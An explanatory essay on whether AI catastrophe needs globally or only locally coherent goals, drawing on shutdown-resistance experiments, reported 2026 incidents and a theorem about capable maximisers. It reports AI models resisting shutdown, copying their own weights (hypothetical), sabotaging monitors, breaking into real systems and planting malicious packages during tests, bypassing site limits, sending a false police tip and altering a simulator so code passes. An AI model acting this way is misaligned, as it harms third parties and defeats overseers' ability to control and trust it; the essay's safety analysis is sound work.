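# Whether catastrophic harm from AI requires global goal coherence or only local coherence

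## The argument that one purposeful session is enough

Researchers who think an AI system might cause a catastrophe disagree about how consistent such a system would have to be. Some think it would need global coherence, which means that it pursues the same goal in all or most of the situations it meets. Others think local coherence is enough, which means that it holds to one goal through a single dangerous sequence of actions, whatever it does the rest of the time. The disagreement matters because present AI systems are visibly inconsistent. That inconsistency protects people, perhaps a great deal, if catastrophe requires global coherence, but much less if local coherence is enough.

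### Sessions and goals

The systems at issue are mostly language-model agents. A language model is a program that produces a continuation of a given text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training and normally doesn't change while people use the model. Engineers turn the model into an agent by putting it in a loop. The model writes a command, other software runs the command and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task ends. A session is one continuous run of this loop, from first input to last action. A company can run thousands of sessions at once from the same weights. Sessions differ because their contexts (the instructions, files and tools) differ, and because the software usually picks each next word partly at random, so two runs on identical input can still produce different results.

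Nothing passes from one session to the next unless somebody arranges for it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in November 2025 that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. As a remedy, Anthropic described a setup, in a post on long-running applications, in which one agent broke a product description into a task list and a coding agent then built the features one at a time, leaving written notes and files for its successor. Lance Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, counted durable sessions and repairable memory among the things that long-running agents need besides a capable model. The separation between sessions therefore depends on how a system is engineered, and engineers are working to bridge it. A deployment, meaning an organisation's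 use of a model for some purpose over time, may contain many sessions linked by such notes.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), written for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace roughly described a preference as something in a creature's inner workings that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Grace also warned that an observer who can rationalise a string of behaviour as coherent has not shown that it is. A coding agent that deletes a database has perhaps just blundered. But suppose the system refuses the agent's first attempt, and the agent then finds a second set of credentials, deletes the database and the logs, and reports that the database was missing when it arrived. It is natural to say this agent has a goal, because its actions change with the obstacles while the outcome stays the same. One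 long session can contain enough obstacles to provide the range of circumstances that Grace's test requires. If a single session could not, the idea of local coherence would be empty. None of this requires the agent to have feelings or to want anything in the way a person does.

Exfiltration and sabotage are two harmful acts that come up constantly in this debate. In exfiltration, an AI copies its own weights to computers that its developer does not control, so the developer can no longer switch off or retrain the copy. In sabotage, an AI deliberately undermines the work, systems or decisions of the organisation that uses it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, counts such tampering as sabotage only if it raises the risk of a later catastrophe, so the act need not itself be the catastrophe.

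In a hypothetical case, an AI developer runs a coding agent inside the company 10,000 times from the same weights. In 9,999 sessions, the agent writes the code it should, reports failed tests honestly and stays within its permissions. In the remaining session, while repairing the storage system that holds the company's models, it copies its own weights to a rented server outside the company. It splits the transfer into pieces small enough to stay below an alarm threshold, and describes the session as a routine repair in its closing summary. In a variant, the agent instead plants a subtle flaw in the software the company uses to monitor its models. In both versions, the agent would score 99.99% for good behavior, averaged over all sessions. These numbers are invented and are not an estimate of how real agents behave.

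### The single-minded maximiser and the hot mess

The older picture of AI catastrophe does not include such an agent. It describes a machine far more intelligent than any human that pursues one goal, which its makers specified slightly wrongly. In the stock example, a paperclip company tells its machine to maximise production, and the machine concludes that the best plan involves overthrowing governments and paving the Earth with factories. The argument applies to many other goals too, because it relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

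In March 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a research scientist at Google Brain, published a blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that laid out this picture in four steps. First, people build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans. Then they, or the machines themselves, build superintelligent ones. Those machines are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal their programming or training gave them. Finally, a goal even slightly at odds with human values ends in disaster. Sohl-Dickstein objected to the third step, which he thought relied on an unstated assumption of "supercoherence", meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. He saw little sign of it in humans or in the language models of the day. Humans, apparently the smartest creatures, pursue inconsistent and shifting goals and constantly sabotage themselves. When the models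 misbehaved, it was almost never because they were following some clear goal in place of their instructions, and small changes in wording or random seed could alter what they did.

Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite, that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, and supported this with a small survey of colleagues. In 2026, Anthropic published a research post that tested the hypothesis by measuring current models. Sohl-Dickstein used the hypothesis to distinguish two kinds of AI failure. An agent that narrowly pursues a wrong goal could threaten humanity's existence, while one that pursues no consistent goal would cause harms more like industrial accidents or misinformation. He took further comfort in the thought that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent system might seem cooperative until it turned on people.

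The coding agent falls between the two kinds. It pursues no consistent goal across its 10,000 sessions, so by that measure it belongs with the industrial accidents. But it acted purposefully in the one session that matters, and the other 9,999 don't make the problem obvious.

Sohl-Dickstein also supplied a reason for doubting his own conclusion. An agent's effective capability, he suggested, is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently:

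effective capability ≈ total capability × coherent fraction

If total capability grows tenfold while the coherent fraction halves, effective capability still grows fivefold. A more intelligent system could therefore be less coherent and more dangerous at the same time. He left the question of which factor changes faster to experiment.

In the forum discussion of the post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the researcher Lauro Langosco argued for looking at how much influence a system exerts on its environment rather than at how coherent it is. On this view, a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is a "hot mess". Langosco gave the example of humans, who are a mess but still build helicopters and roads, which would be very unlikely to exist in a world where nobody was trying to build them.

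Another participant rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the standpoint of amoebas, who might reassure themselves that humans are too muddled to be a threat, even though humans kill them with bleach, mostly without noticing. The participant concluded that greater coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing harm, and that anyone relying on incoherence for safety must show that incoherence grows fast enough to offset the growth in power. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), by Jakub Kraus, made a milder point. Sohl-Dickstein's respondents had rated the US Congress among the least coherent organisations, but Kraus thought that a Congress with the power to achieve almost anything would still pursue useful means effectively, since instrumental convergence requires agents to be only somewhat coherent.

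Most of these replies make a different argument from the local-coherence one. The amoeba parody covers harm that nobody intends. Congress is moderately coherent all the time, whereas the local-coherence argument concerns a system that is sharply coherent in one run and harmless in the rest. Two remarks from the same exchange come closer. Kraus observed that a single language model can play different characters, some more goal-directed than others. Another commenter expected a superintelligent system to contain several threads of activity that would each look supercoherent, alongside other behaviour that was looser and more exploratory. Such a system would be coherent in parts but not overall.

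Later writers tied the idea to the demands of an agent's work. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), a report on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, argued that AI systems capable of large-scale scientific research will probably pursue unwanted goals, with catastrophic results. The forum version, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, said explicitly that the danger does not require an AI to be "optimally goal-directed" in all situations. The level of goal-directedness and general ability needed for hard research would be enough for a misaligned system to cause catastrophe. Research equivalent to years of human labour would also give the system many chances to do something irreversible.

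In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists what must be true of an AI before it seeks power in ways nobody intended. It must be able to search over plans and choose between them. Planning must drive its behaviour "in this specific case". Its later behaviour must be coherent enough to carry the plan out, which people often fail to manage when they resolve to go to the gym every day. It must also consider a plan that involves going rogue, and care about consequences over a long enough period for the power to be useful. Each condition concerns a particular plan and its execution, not what the AI does on other occasions.

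### Two notions of goal-directedness

The clearest statement of the contrast comes from *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a written dialogue between two researchers. (A consequentialist, in this literature, is an agent that picks its actions for the results they will bring about.) One of the two, named Matt, opened by separating two things that people mean when they call a system goal-directed:

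- The system has a fixed goal and works towards it capably in every context.
- The system is able to work towards goals capably, but which goal it pursues, if any, may depend on the context.

Matt thought that a highly capable system must be able to pursue goals but need not have a fixed one, and that a fixed goal is far more obviously dangerous. The other participant replied that a system whose goals depend on context is unstable, because it would change once it reflected on itself. If so, local coherence would be only a temporary stage on the way to global coherence.

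The coding agent has the ability but lacks the fixed goal. Defenders of the local-coherence argument hold that this is enough for catastrophe, provided that some context brings out a harmful goal. That condition is substantial, because an agent can be locally coherent for months without being dangerous. Matt's example was an AI that can carry a machine-learning project through six months, identifying an objective, testing ideas and revising its plans. It might be capable of hacking into a server to get more processors but see no reason to. It would be goal-directed about which experiment to run next, but not about obtaining hardware by any available route. Local coherence is therefore at most one cause of a catastrophe, which also requires a harmful aim or a harmful choice of means.

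### The argument in four premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Harm comes from sequences of acts. A goal does damage only through what an agent does in pursuit of it.
2. Some catastrophic sequences fit within one session, or within one deployment.
3. A capable agent can hold an aim for that long.
4. What the model does in other sessions does not undo the harm.

It follows that an AI could purposefully cause a catastrophe without global coherence, and that inconsistency between sessions is not in itself a defence.

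The argument concludes that a bad session could happen, but its four premises don't establish whether one occurs once in ten thousand runs, once in ten billion, or never. An estimate of risk needs both that rate and the chance that somebody stops the session in time. Critics who accept every premise may therefore still think the danger is small. Defenders claim too much when they present the argument as settling the size of the danger.

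Few people dispute premise 1, but it doesn't cover every route to disaster. Carlsmith distinguishes a single AI's bid for power from cases in which several AIs go rogue independently and humans lose control through the combined effect of their actions. In those cases, no single sequence contains the catastrophe. An AI can also cause harm without a harmful aim. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relays Nate Soares's observation that an AI can cause damage just by being sloppy when it launches subordinate agents. These additional routes don't rule out disaster through one purposeful session.

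Premise 2 is more open to objection. Large-scale power takes time to acquire and more time to use, and Carlsmith expects many of the worst forms of rogue behaviour to require patience. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle gain from hacking into extra computers but not have time to do it. In the exfiltration case, when the transfer ends, a file is on a rented server and nobody has been harmed. The outcome then depends on the copies, each of which starts afresh from the same weights that behaved well in 9,999 sessions out of 10,000. For the theft to become a catastrophe, the first session would have to leave notes or software that reliably put later sessions into the harmful frame, or someone with bad intentions would have to find the file.

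That is why the premise includes the words "or within one deployment". They are a real concession, because if the harm needs a deployment rather than a single session, the aim has to persist from one session to the next, which makes premise 3 harder to satisfy. The flaw planted in the monitoring software is a better case for the defenders because it stays in place without further effort, although it too causes no harm until some later misbehaviour gets past the weakened monitor.

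Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis counts against premise 3 only if the incoherence occurs within a session. An agent may vary a lot between runs yet be steady within each one. A member of the team behind the 2026 experiments drew this distinction when replying to the critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, saying that the team had studied consistency across samples and that whether errors within one transcript are consistent with each other was a separate matter. Commercial pressure also favors the premise. Carlsmith points out that developers already aim for planning and reliable execution when they build agents to complete a week-long coding project or run a company. A developer cannot easily make an agent reliable for this work but unreliable in a session where its aim is bad.

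A more promising objection accepts that the agent could hold a dangerous aim but doubts that it would form one. Matt's research agent, for example, knows how to seize processors but never treats doing so as an option. Carlsmith adds that an agent that does consider going rogue must still find it worthwhile. He compares it to an employee who thinks about hacking her company's payment system for $10 million, with even odds of success and a life on the run if it works. She may like her job, dislike stealing or fear getting caught, and any of these can be enough to stop her. Carlsmith thinks AI development leads by default towards agents that can plan and care about outcomes. He finds it much less clear whether the incentives would favour going rogue, even for superintelligent agents.

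Premise 4 seems obviously true once the harm is complete, since good conduct in a later session cannot undo a theft of model weights. But other sessions can matter before then. Suppose one session plants a flaw in the company's code, and a second session of the same model reviews it. If the harmful aim came only from the first session's context, the reviewer has no reason to cover for it and may well report the flaw. If the agent were globally coherent, the reviewer would share the aim and could help hide the flaw. So even someone who accepts the argument has reason to care which kind of agent a company is running.

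Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its own reports. In February 2026 it stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited context-dependent misalignment. By August, according to Zvi, the company was defining misalignment as a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context, which makes a single session the natural place to look for it. In the August report, Anthropic separates pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs and so should show up in testing, from context-dependent misalignment, whose triggers are narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic was more confident that severe pervasive misalignment was absent than that the expected harm from undiscovered context-dependent misalignment was low. Zvi doubts that the narrower kind is much less dangerous and suspects it could be worse. He notes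 that the trigger might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a position in which it stands to gain a great deal. In the invented case, the one bad session would then happen on the day the agent was repairing the storage system because it could reach the weights that day.

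## How a dangerous step can serve an ordinary task

The hypothetical coding agent that copied its own weights on the one day it could reach them need not have started that session with a harmful aim. To finish an ordinary task, an agent may need more memory, someone else's password or an hour's delay before the machine restarts, and it may take these things for that purpose. In that case, only the means it uses to pursue the user's aim are dangerous.

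The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of instrumental convergence in 2012, which moves from what would help agents to what they will probably pursue. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, splits this into two claims and adds a third that an argument for catastrophe also needs:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power or money, would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
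- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is hard to dispute because a program can't finish a task once someone switches it off. Almost any task therefore gives an agent some reason to stay on. Whether the agent acts on that reason is a separate question, which researchers can test.

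### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on with the maths. It sometimes did so even when Palisade had told it beforehand to comply if a shutdown came. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the same less often.

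Some people took this for an instinct for survival. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how the team rebuilt the test to look for a more mundane explanation. The team instructed Gemini to run one command repeatedly. Each call returned a problem, until a final one returned an instruction to submit all the answers. The third call returned a problem and a notice that the next call would shut the machine down. To comply, the model had to make that call anyway and lose its chance to submit. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model made the call as its very next action, and it ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

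| Version of the test (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, no warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Explicit statement that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
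| Original instructions, with the shutdown notice only after the model submits its answers | 100% |

The 7% is less alarming than it sounds, because in the other 93% of runs the model mostly tried to submit early, save its results or read the files involved. But some of the failures after the advance warning were attempts to disable the shutdown script. In every non-compliant run, Gemini's reasoning just after the notice mentioned a need to finish the main task, or at least not to lose the work so far. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, so its rates and DeepMind's are not comparable. DeepMind's team also tried its clarified instructions on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, with 500 runs per version, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown.

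The last row of the table is the best evidence on whether the model had an intrinsic aim of staying on. In those runs, the model had no special clause about precedence and no work left to do. If it valued its own continuation at all, it could have resisted without losing any maths answers, but it complied every time. The runs with the clarified instructions are weaker evidence, because an explicit order might simply override a mild preference for staying on. No version combined a finished task with the threat of being wiped, which would have been the cleanest test.

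There are other reasons for caution. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or thirty sessions in ten thousand, so a test of that size could miss the invented coding agent's misbehavior, which occurred in one session in ten thousand. Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced resistance without ending it, and they did worse than DeepMind's when the DeepMind team ran them in its environment. Gemini's reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, in 33% of the non-compliant runs in the original version and 89% of the smaller number that followed a warning. Much of the resistance may therefore have been an attempt to pass a test. All three models have since had several successors.

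Google DeepMind concluded that the environment gives little evidence of self-preservation as an end in itself, and that it points more to accidents from ambiguous instructions than to a model with its own agenda. That seems right. The results also illustrate Thorstad's distinction. Gemini would lose its maths answers if it was shut down under either set of instructions, so staying on was equally useful in both versions. Goal Realization therefore held in both, but Gemini stopped trying to stay on once the instructions were clarified.

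### A new goal each time

A commenter on the write-up objected that the team had missed what made the data interesting, and one of the researchers replied. Their exchange is a clear debate over whether an agent needs a lasting goal to be dangerous.

The commenter's concern was that as systems become more capable, they will notice that many things people don't want them to do would help with their tasks, not that they have a survival instinct. Avoiding shutdown is only the most obvious example. Even when an explicit order stops the behaviour, the model may have reasoned its way to the forbidden step and merely given the order more weight. The commenter also doubted that orders could cover every such step, since nobody can list them all in advance. DeepMind's wording, for example, would stop a model from resisting shutdown but not from reporting its user to the government.

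The researcher answered by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, an agent resists shutdown because, in the situation at hand, shutdown would interrupt its task. In the general kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. Since the narrow kind was enough to explain every result, the researcher stopped counting the case as evidence for the general kind, but allowed that a subtle version of the general kind might exist.

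The commenter thought this distinction mattered little, because a means is convergent when it helps with many tasks under many circumstances. A model that reasons its way to the useful step in one session needs only to think a little harder to find it in the next. The commenter then imagined a system that receives an entirely different goal every time it starts. Gaining resources and staying switched on would still be the best way to pursue almost all of those goals. The sessions would all seek power, though they shared no goal and no sense of being the same agent, and the risk would be about the same as from a system with one permanent goal.

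The researcher thought the real disagreement was whether a model adopts whatever goal its instructions contain or has a goal of its own that carries over between contexts. The researcher saw the first kind as a powerful and dangerous tool, and the second as a dangerous agent in its own right. If developers can set each session's goal in plain language, they can also add constraints that take priority over it. The researcher suggested a very broad one: never do anything your creators would disapprove of if they knew about it and understood its intent and consequences. More capable models should understand such a constraint better, so this kind of control should get easier over time.

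The commenter expected the opposite trend. In this view, current models obey because they do not yet reason about means well enough to become attached to them. Developers will keep training models for long and difficult tasks, and an agent that ignored useful intermediate steps would do badly at those tasks. Both predictions are plausible and could be partly true, because models could become better at both understanding a constraint and finding the gaps in it.

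### Three sessions on one server

Suppose a company runs three sessions of the same model on a shared server: one to repair a payroll program, one to fit a sales forecast, and one to translate a 400-page manual. The server runs short of memory, and an administrator announces a restart at four o'clock that will wipe unfinished work. Although none of the tasks is about memory or restarts, every session would do better with more memory and a later restart, as the commenter predicts. This is true even if the sessions never communicate. Somebody who saw only what the sessions tried to acquire might mistake them for one agent with one plan.

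Each session would also do better without the other. The payroll session can free memory by stopping the forecast session's processes, and the forecast session has no reason to help hide this. A model with one lasting goal could divide the memory among its sessions to serve that goal, and each session could help hide what the others did. So the commenter's claim that the risk is about the same looks too strong. Sessions that converge on the same means may compete, which makes them easier to catch and less able to work together, unless one of them finds a way to change the others' goals.

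The size of each task also matters. More memory is useful to the translation session only until it finishes the manual. The motive to get more memory arises again in each session and ends when that session does.

Suppose the company tries to govern the sessions with plain-language instructions and adds one saying that restarts take precedence over unfinished work. Going by the DeepMind results, all three sessions would then allow the restart. But the payroll session still stops other people's processes, because no rule forbids it. When the company forbids that too, the forecast session borrows a colleague's idle account on another server. New problems could keep appearing like this for weeks, which is what the commenter meant by saying that patches won't last.

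So the company switches to the researcher's broad rule and forbids anything it would disapprove of if it understood what was being done, which covers the processes, the account and whatever comes next. But the rule works only if the session correctly judges what the company would disapprove of, and it must judge this while doing a task that would go better if the company had no objection. Anthropic published a good deal of evidence in 2026 on whether models judge well in that position.

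### Where real tasks led

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four incidents involving four models and seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Every run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model attacks a target machine to retrieve hidden text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access and did not state which systems were in scope.

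In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to get a flag in a puzzle and set out to plant malicious software in the public repository from which most Python software comes. It needed an account to publish there and an email address to open the account, and it seemed at first to need a phone number to get the email address. Phone numbers cost money, so the model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider, opened the account and published the software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database. The exercise had nothing to do with money, but the model looked for it because getting the flag seemed to depend on it, five steps down the chain.

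This is close to what the local-coherence argument describes. In a single session, an agent took purposeful and harmful actions over many hours, and Anthropic found no evidence that it had a goal beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. The harm was far from catastrophic, but the incident shows that an agent can take many steps that are useful for a task without having any lasting goal.

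The incidents give mixed evidence about constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised its target as a real company, but assumed the company was a permitted target because it was reachable from the exercise and had the same name as the fictional target. When investigators re-ran parts of that session with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which is what the DeepMind researcher would hope for. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, but this may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most re-runs.

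Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When investigators edited the record to make the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but carried on much as before. It stopped only when it was given unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. Investigators also showed the individual pieces of evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the session, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. So the same model judged the evidence better outside the task than during it. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and had seen milder forms of it before. For example, Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical.

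This is a problem for any constraint that depends on the agent's own judgement. A broad rule against actions people would object to might fail without the model ever disobeying it, because the model concludes each time that the rule doesn't apply. Better training may reduce the problem. In a simulated replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems could be lower.

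These models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that ship with released versions, and the company thinks such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes more mundane cases. They fall into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the security tests.

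Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributed most of the bypasses to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and used it only to complete the calculation. Not every case fits this pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. It misunderstood how the website worked and was not choosing to bypass a restriction to finish the task.

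Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly bar it from submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought the model was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone. The episode is not useful evidence of power-seeking, but it is fairly good evidence that lists of prohibitions can leave gaps, since presumably nobody thought of this harmful act when writing the list.

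Some experiments fit less well with the explanation that a model takes a dangerous step to complete its task. Anthropic has collected case studies in which a model acts on a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, such as by protecting another model, shaping an evaluation or steering a human colleague. A model that protects another model when its task gives it no reason to is not doing so to achieve the user's goal. Other incidents show that an ordinary task can lead to a dangerous step, but they don't establish how often dangerous steps have other causes.

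Still, a risk assessment can easily leave out harm that an AI does in order to complete a task. Zvi complains that the main discussion of misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 report focuses on AI that does damage on purpose and gives too little space to AI that does damage incidentally while pursuing something else. He points to the failures at OpenAI that led up to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He grants that the hack might count as intentional harm, but most of the harm he saw in those failures was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's process for training its models.

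### A theorem about capable maximisers

The problem with lists of prohibitions resembles a mathematical result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a designer must give a very capable agent an enormous amount of information about what people value to make it behave safely.

In the model, a true reward function r\* expresses a designer's preferences over outcomes as numbers between −1 and 1. Nobody can write r\* out in full, so the agent works from a fixed approximation, r̂. Both functions score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, which makes the objective consequentialist. The agent knows how its environment works and picks the available policy, or complete plan of behaviour, with the highest expected score under r̂.

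The paper defines a catastrophe using two baselines. One is V₀, the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of r\*. The paper compares such a policy to a humanoid robot running an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other, V̄, is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises the best scoring rule that contains no information about what the designer wants. Such an agent rearranges the world to suit an essentially arbitrary target, so the paper predicts that V̄ will be close to zero and far below V₀. The safety threshold V† lies somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the arbitrary-target case. Expected performance below V† counts as catastrophic.

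The main theorem gives a condition that any safe approximation must meet. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information between the two reward functions, in bits. Any fixed-length message or data set from which the designer could have built r̂ must be at least this large. On the right, p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent aiming at exactly that outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, in this case those of two biased coins that come up heads with the probabilities shown. If the designer supplies fewer bits than the right side, the agent's performance must fall below the threshold.

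The factor 1/p arises because any safe outcome the designer describes may turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs a list of alternatives. A sufficient list has about 1/p entries.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers. Suppose p is one in a million, V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits and the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. If p is one in a billion, the figure is 290 megabytes, still small beside the data that developers use to train models. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger quantities. In their example, an outcome is the entire future record of what a coding agent observes, which might take terabytes to specify, and a list of alternatives might need millions or billions of such records. The claim that safety is out of reach therefore depends on those estimates as much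 as on the proof.

Perhaps surprisingly, the required information falls as the catastrophe becomes more severe. As V† moves down towards V̄ + σ̄/2, both D and the required information shrink to zero. The theorem is therefore strongest for an agent that does somewhat worse than doing nothing, and weakest for one that does as badly as an agent with an arbitrary goal.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People generalise better than this. Someone who learns that a company objects to one stolen password can guess that it would object to the next. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and the paper argues that the bound can stay just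 as large in a deterministic environment where every outcome in a group is equally attainable. The second assumption, which both versions make, is that r\* is independent of the set of results the agent could bring about, so knowing what is attainable tells the agent nothing about what people want. Knowing which policy leads to which result may still provide clues, but the agent in the model doesn't use them because it only maximises r̂.

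The theorem doesn't refute the DeepMind researcher's proposal of a broad rule in plain language. The rule contains very few bits, but it draws on everything the model learned in training about what people object to, and that information counts too. It remains uncertain whether the model has learned enough and whether that knowledge governs its choices under pressure. The Mythos 5 incident is discouraging on the second question.

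Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety limit. So the agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. Its score is now excellent, but the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid both steps if they thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues write that although no single bad outcome is inevitable, there are too many to exclude in advance.

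The agent in this story need not want anything beyond its job, and the theorem does not require the goal to last beyond one run, so a single session with its own scoring rule would qualify. But during that session the agent must be a perfect maximiser with complete knowledge of its environment, which makes it at least as coherent as the machine Sohl-Dickstein doubted anyone would see. The paper does not claim that present systems are like this. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the weights, and the resulting model does not explicitly optimise anything while in use. Whether it might behave as though it did is left to future research. The paper also proves that weaker optimisation can help. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer supplies, some approximation and some sufficiently low level of optimisation will do better than V₀. In the paper's setting, causing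 a disaster takes extraordinary competence, and random or simple behaviour is safe.

### How much power a task is worth

Thorstad's objection doesn't depend on the mathematics. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals doesn't pursue one regardless of what that does to the others. To infer Catastrophic Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, one must show both that AI systems would find power useful and that they would care so little about the consequences that disempowering humanity seemed acceptable.

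Thorstad's 2024 discussion predates the theorem on consequentialist objectives and addresses earlier results. One was a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent agent divides resources among the regions of a universe to maximise the total value it assigns to them. The agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to if the resources would produce more value elsewhere. The payroll session on the shared server is in much the same position if it is indifferent to everybody else's work. Thorstad would ask why we should assume that it is. Existing models can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, and a theorem about agents without moral understanding or motivation doesn't cover agents that have them.

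Thorstad also objects to results that assume almost nothing about the people who design AI, because such results show at most that designers need to use some judgement. According to work by Dmitri Gallow that he cites, Goal Pursuit follows from such weak assumptions only for keeping options open, preserving current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. That list covers avoiding shutdown but does not obviously cover taking over the world.

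Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the theorem by Marklund and colleagues. They never argue that the agent would seek power, so they don't need the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. Their model explicitly includes designers, who supply a limited number of bits. They also answer Thorstad's complaint that many imagined threats have simple technical fixes, since their main point is that fixes for particular failures don't together produce a safe objective. His complaint about agents that are both very wise and very foolish still applies, because their agent knows its environment completely but never uses that knowledge to work out what its designer would have wanted.

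The incidents partly support Thorstad, because the models took roughly what the task called for and some stopped when they recognised real harm. But the Mythos 5 run counts against him. A capacity for moral judgement gave little protection there because the model explained away the facts that would have prompted that judgement, whereas Thorstad's would-be bank robber knows that the bank is real.

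For most tasks, the step from some power to catastrophic power looks large. An agent translating a manual needs a little memory, and seizing a data centre would take longer than finishing the translation. But this depends on the task being small. If an agent were told to keep a company ahead of all its rivals for ten years, more money, computing power or influence would always help. An agent that took the instruction literally would have reason to keep acquiring them for as long as its session or deployment lasted.

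## Whether goals tied to one context stay there

If an agent gets a new goal in each session and that goal stays there, its motive for taking resources ends with the session. This could fail in two ways. The agent might apply planning skills it learned for research to theft, which would make it dangerous within a single session. Or a goal formed in one context might guide its behaviour in others, which would make it the globally coherent agent described in older accounts. People often treat these as one question, but the evidence on them differs.

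### A research project short of processors

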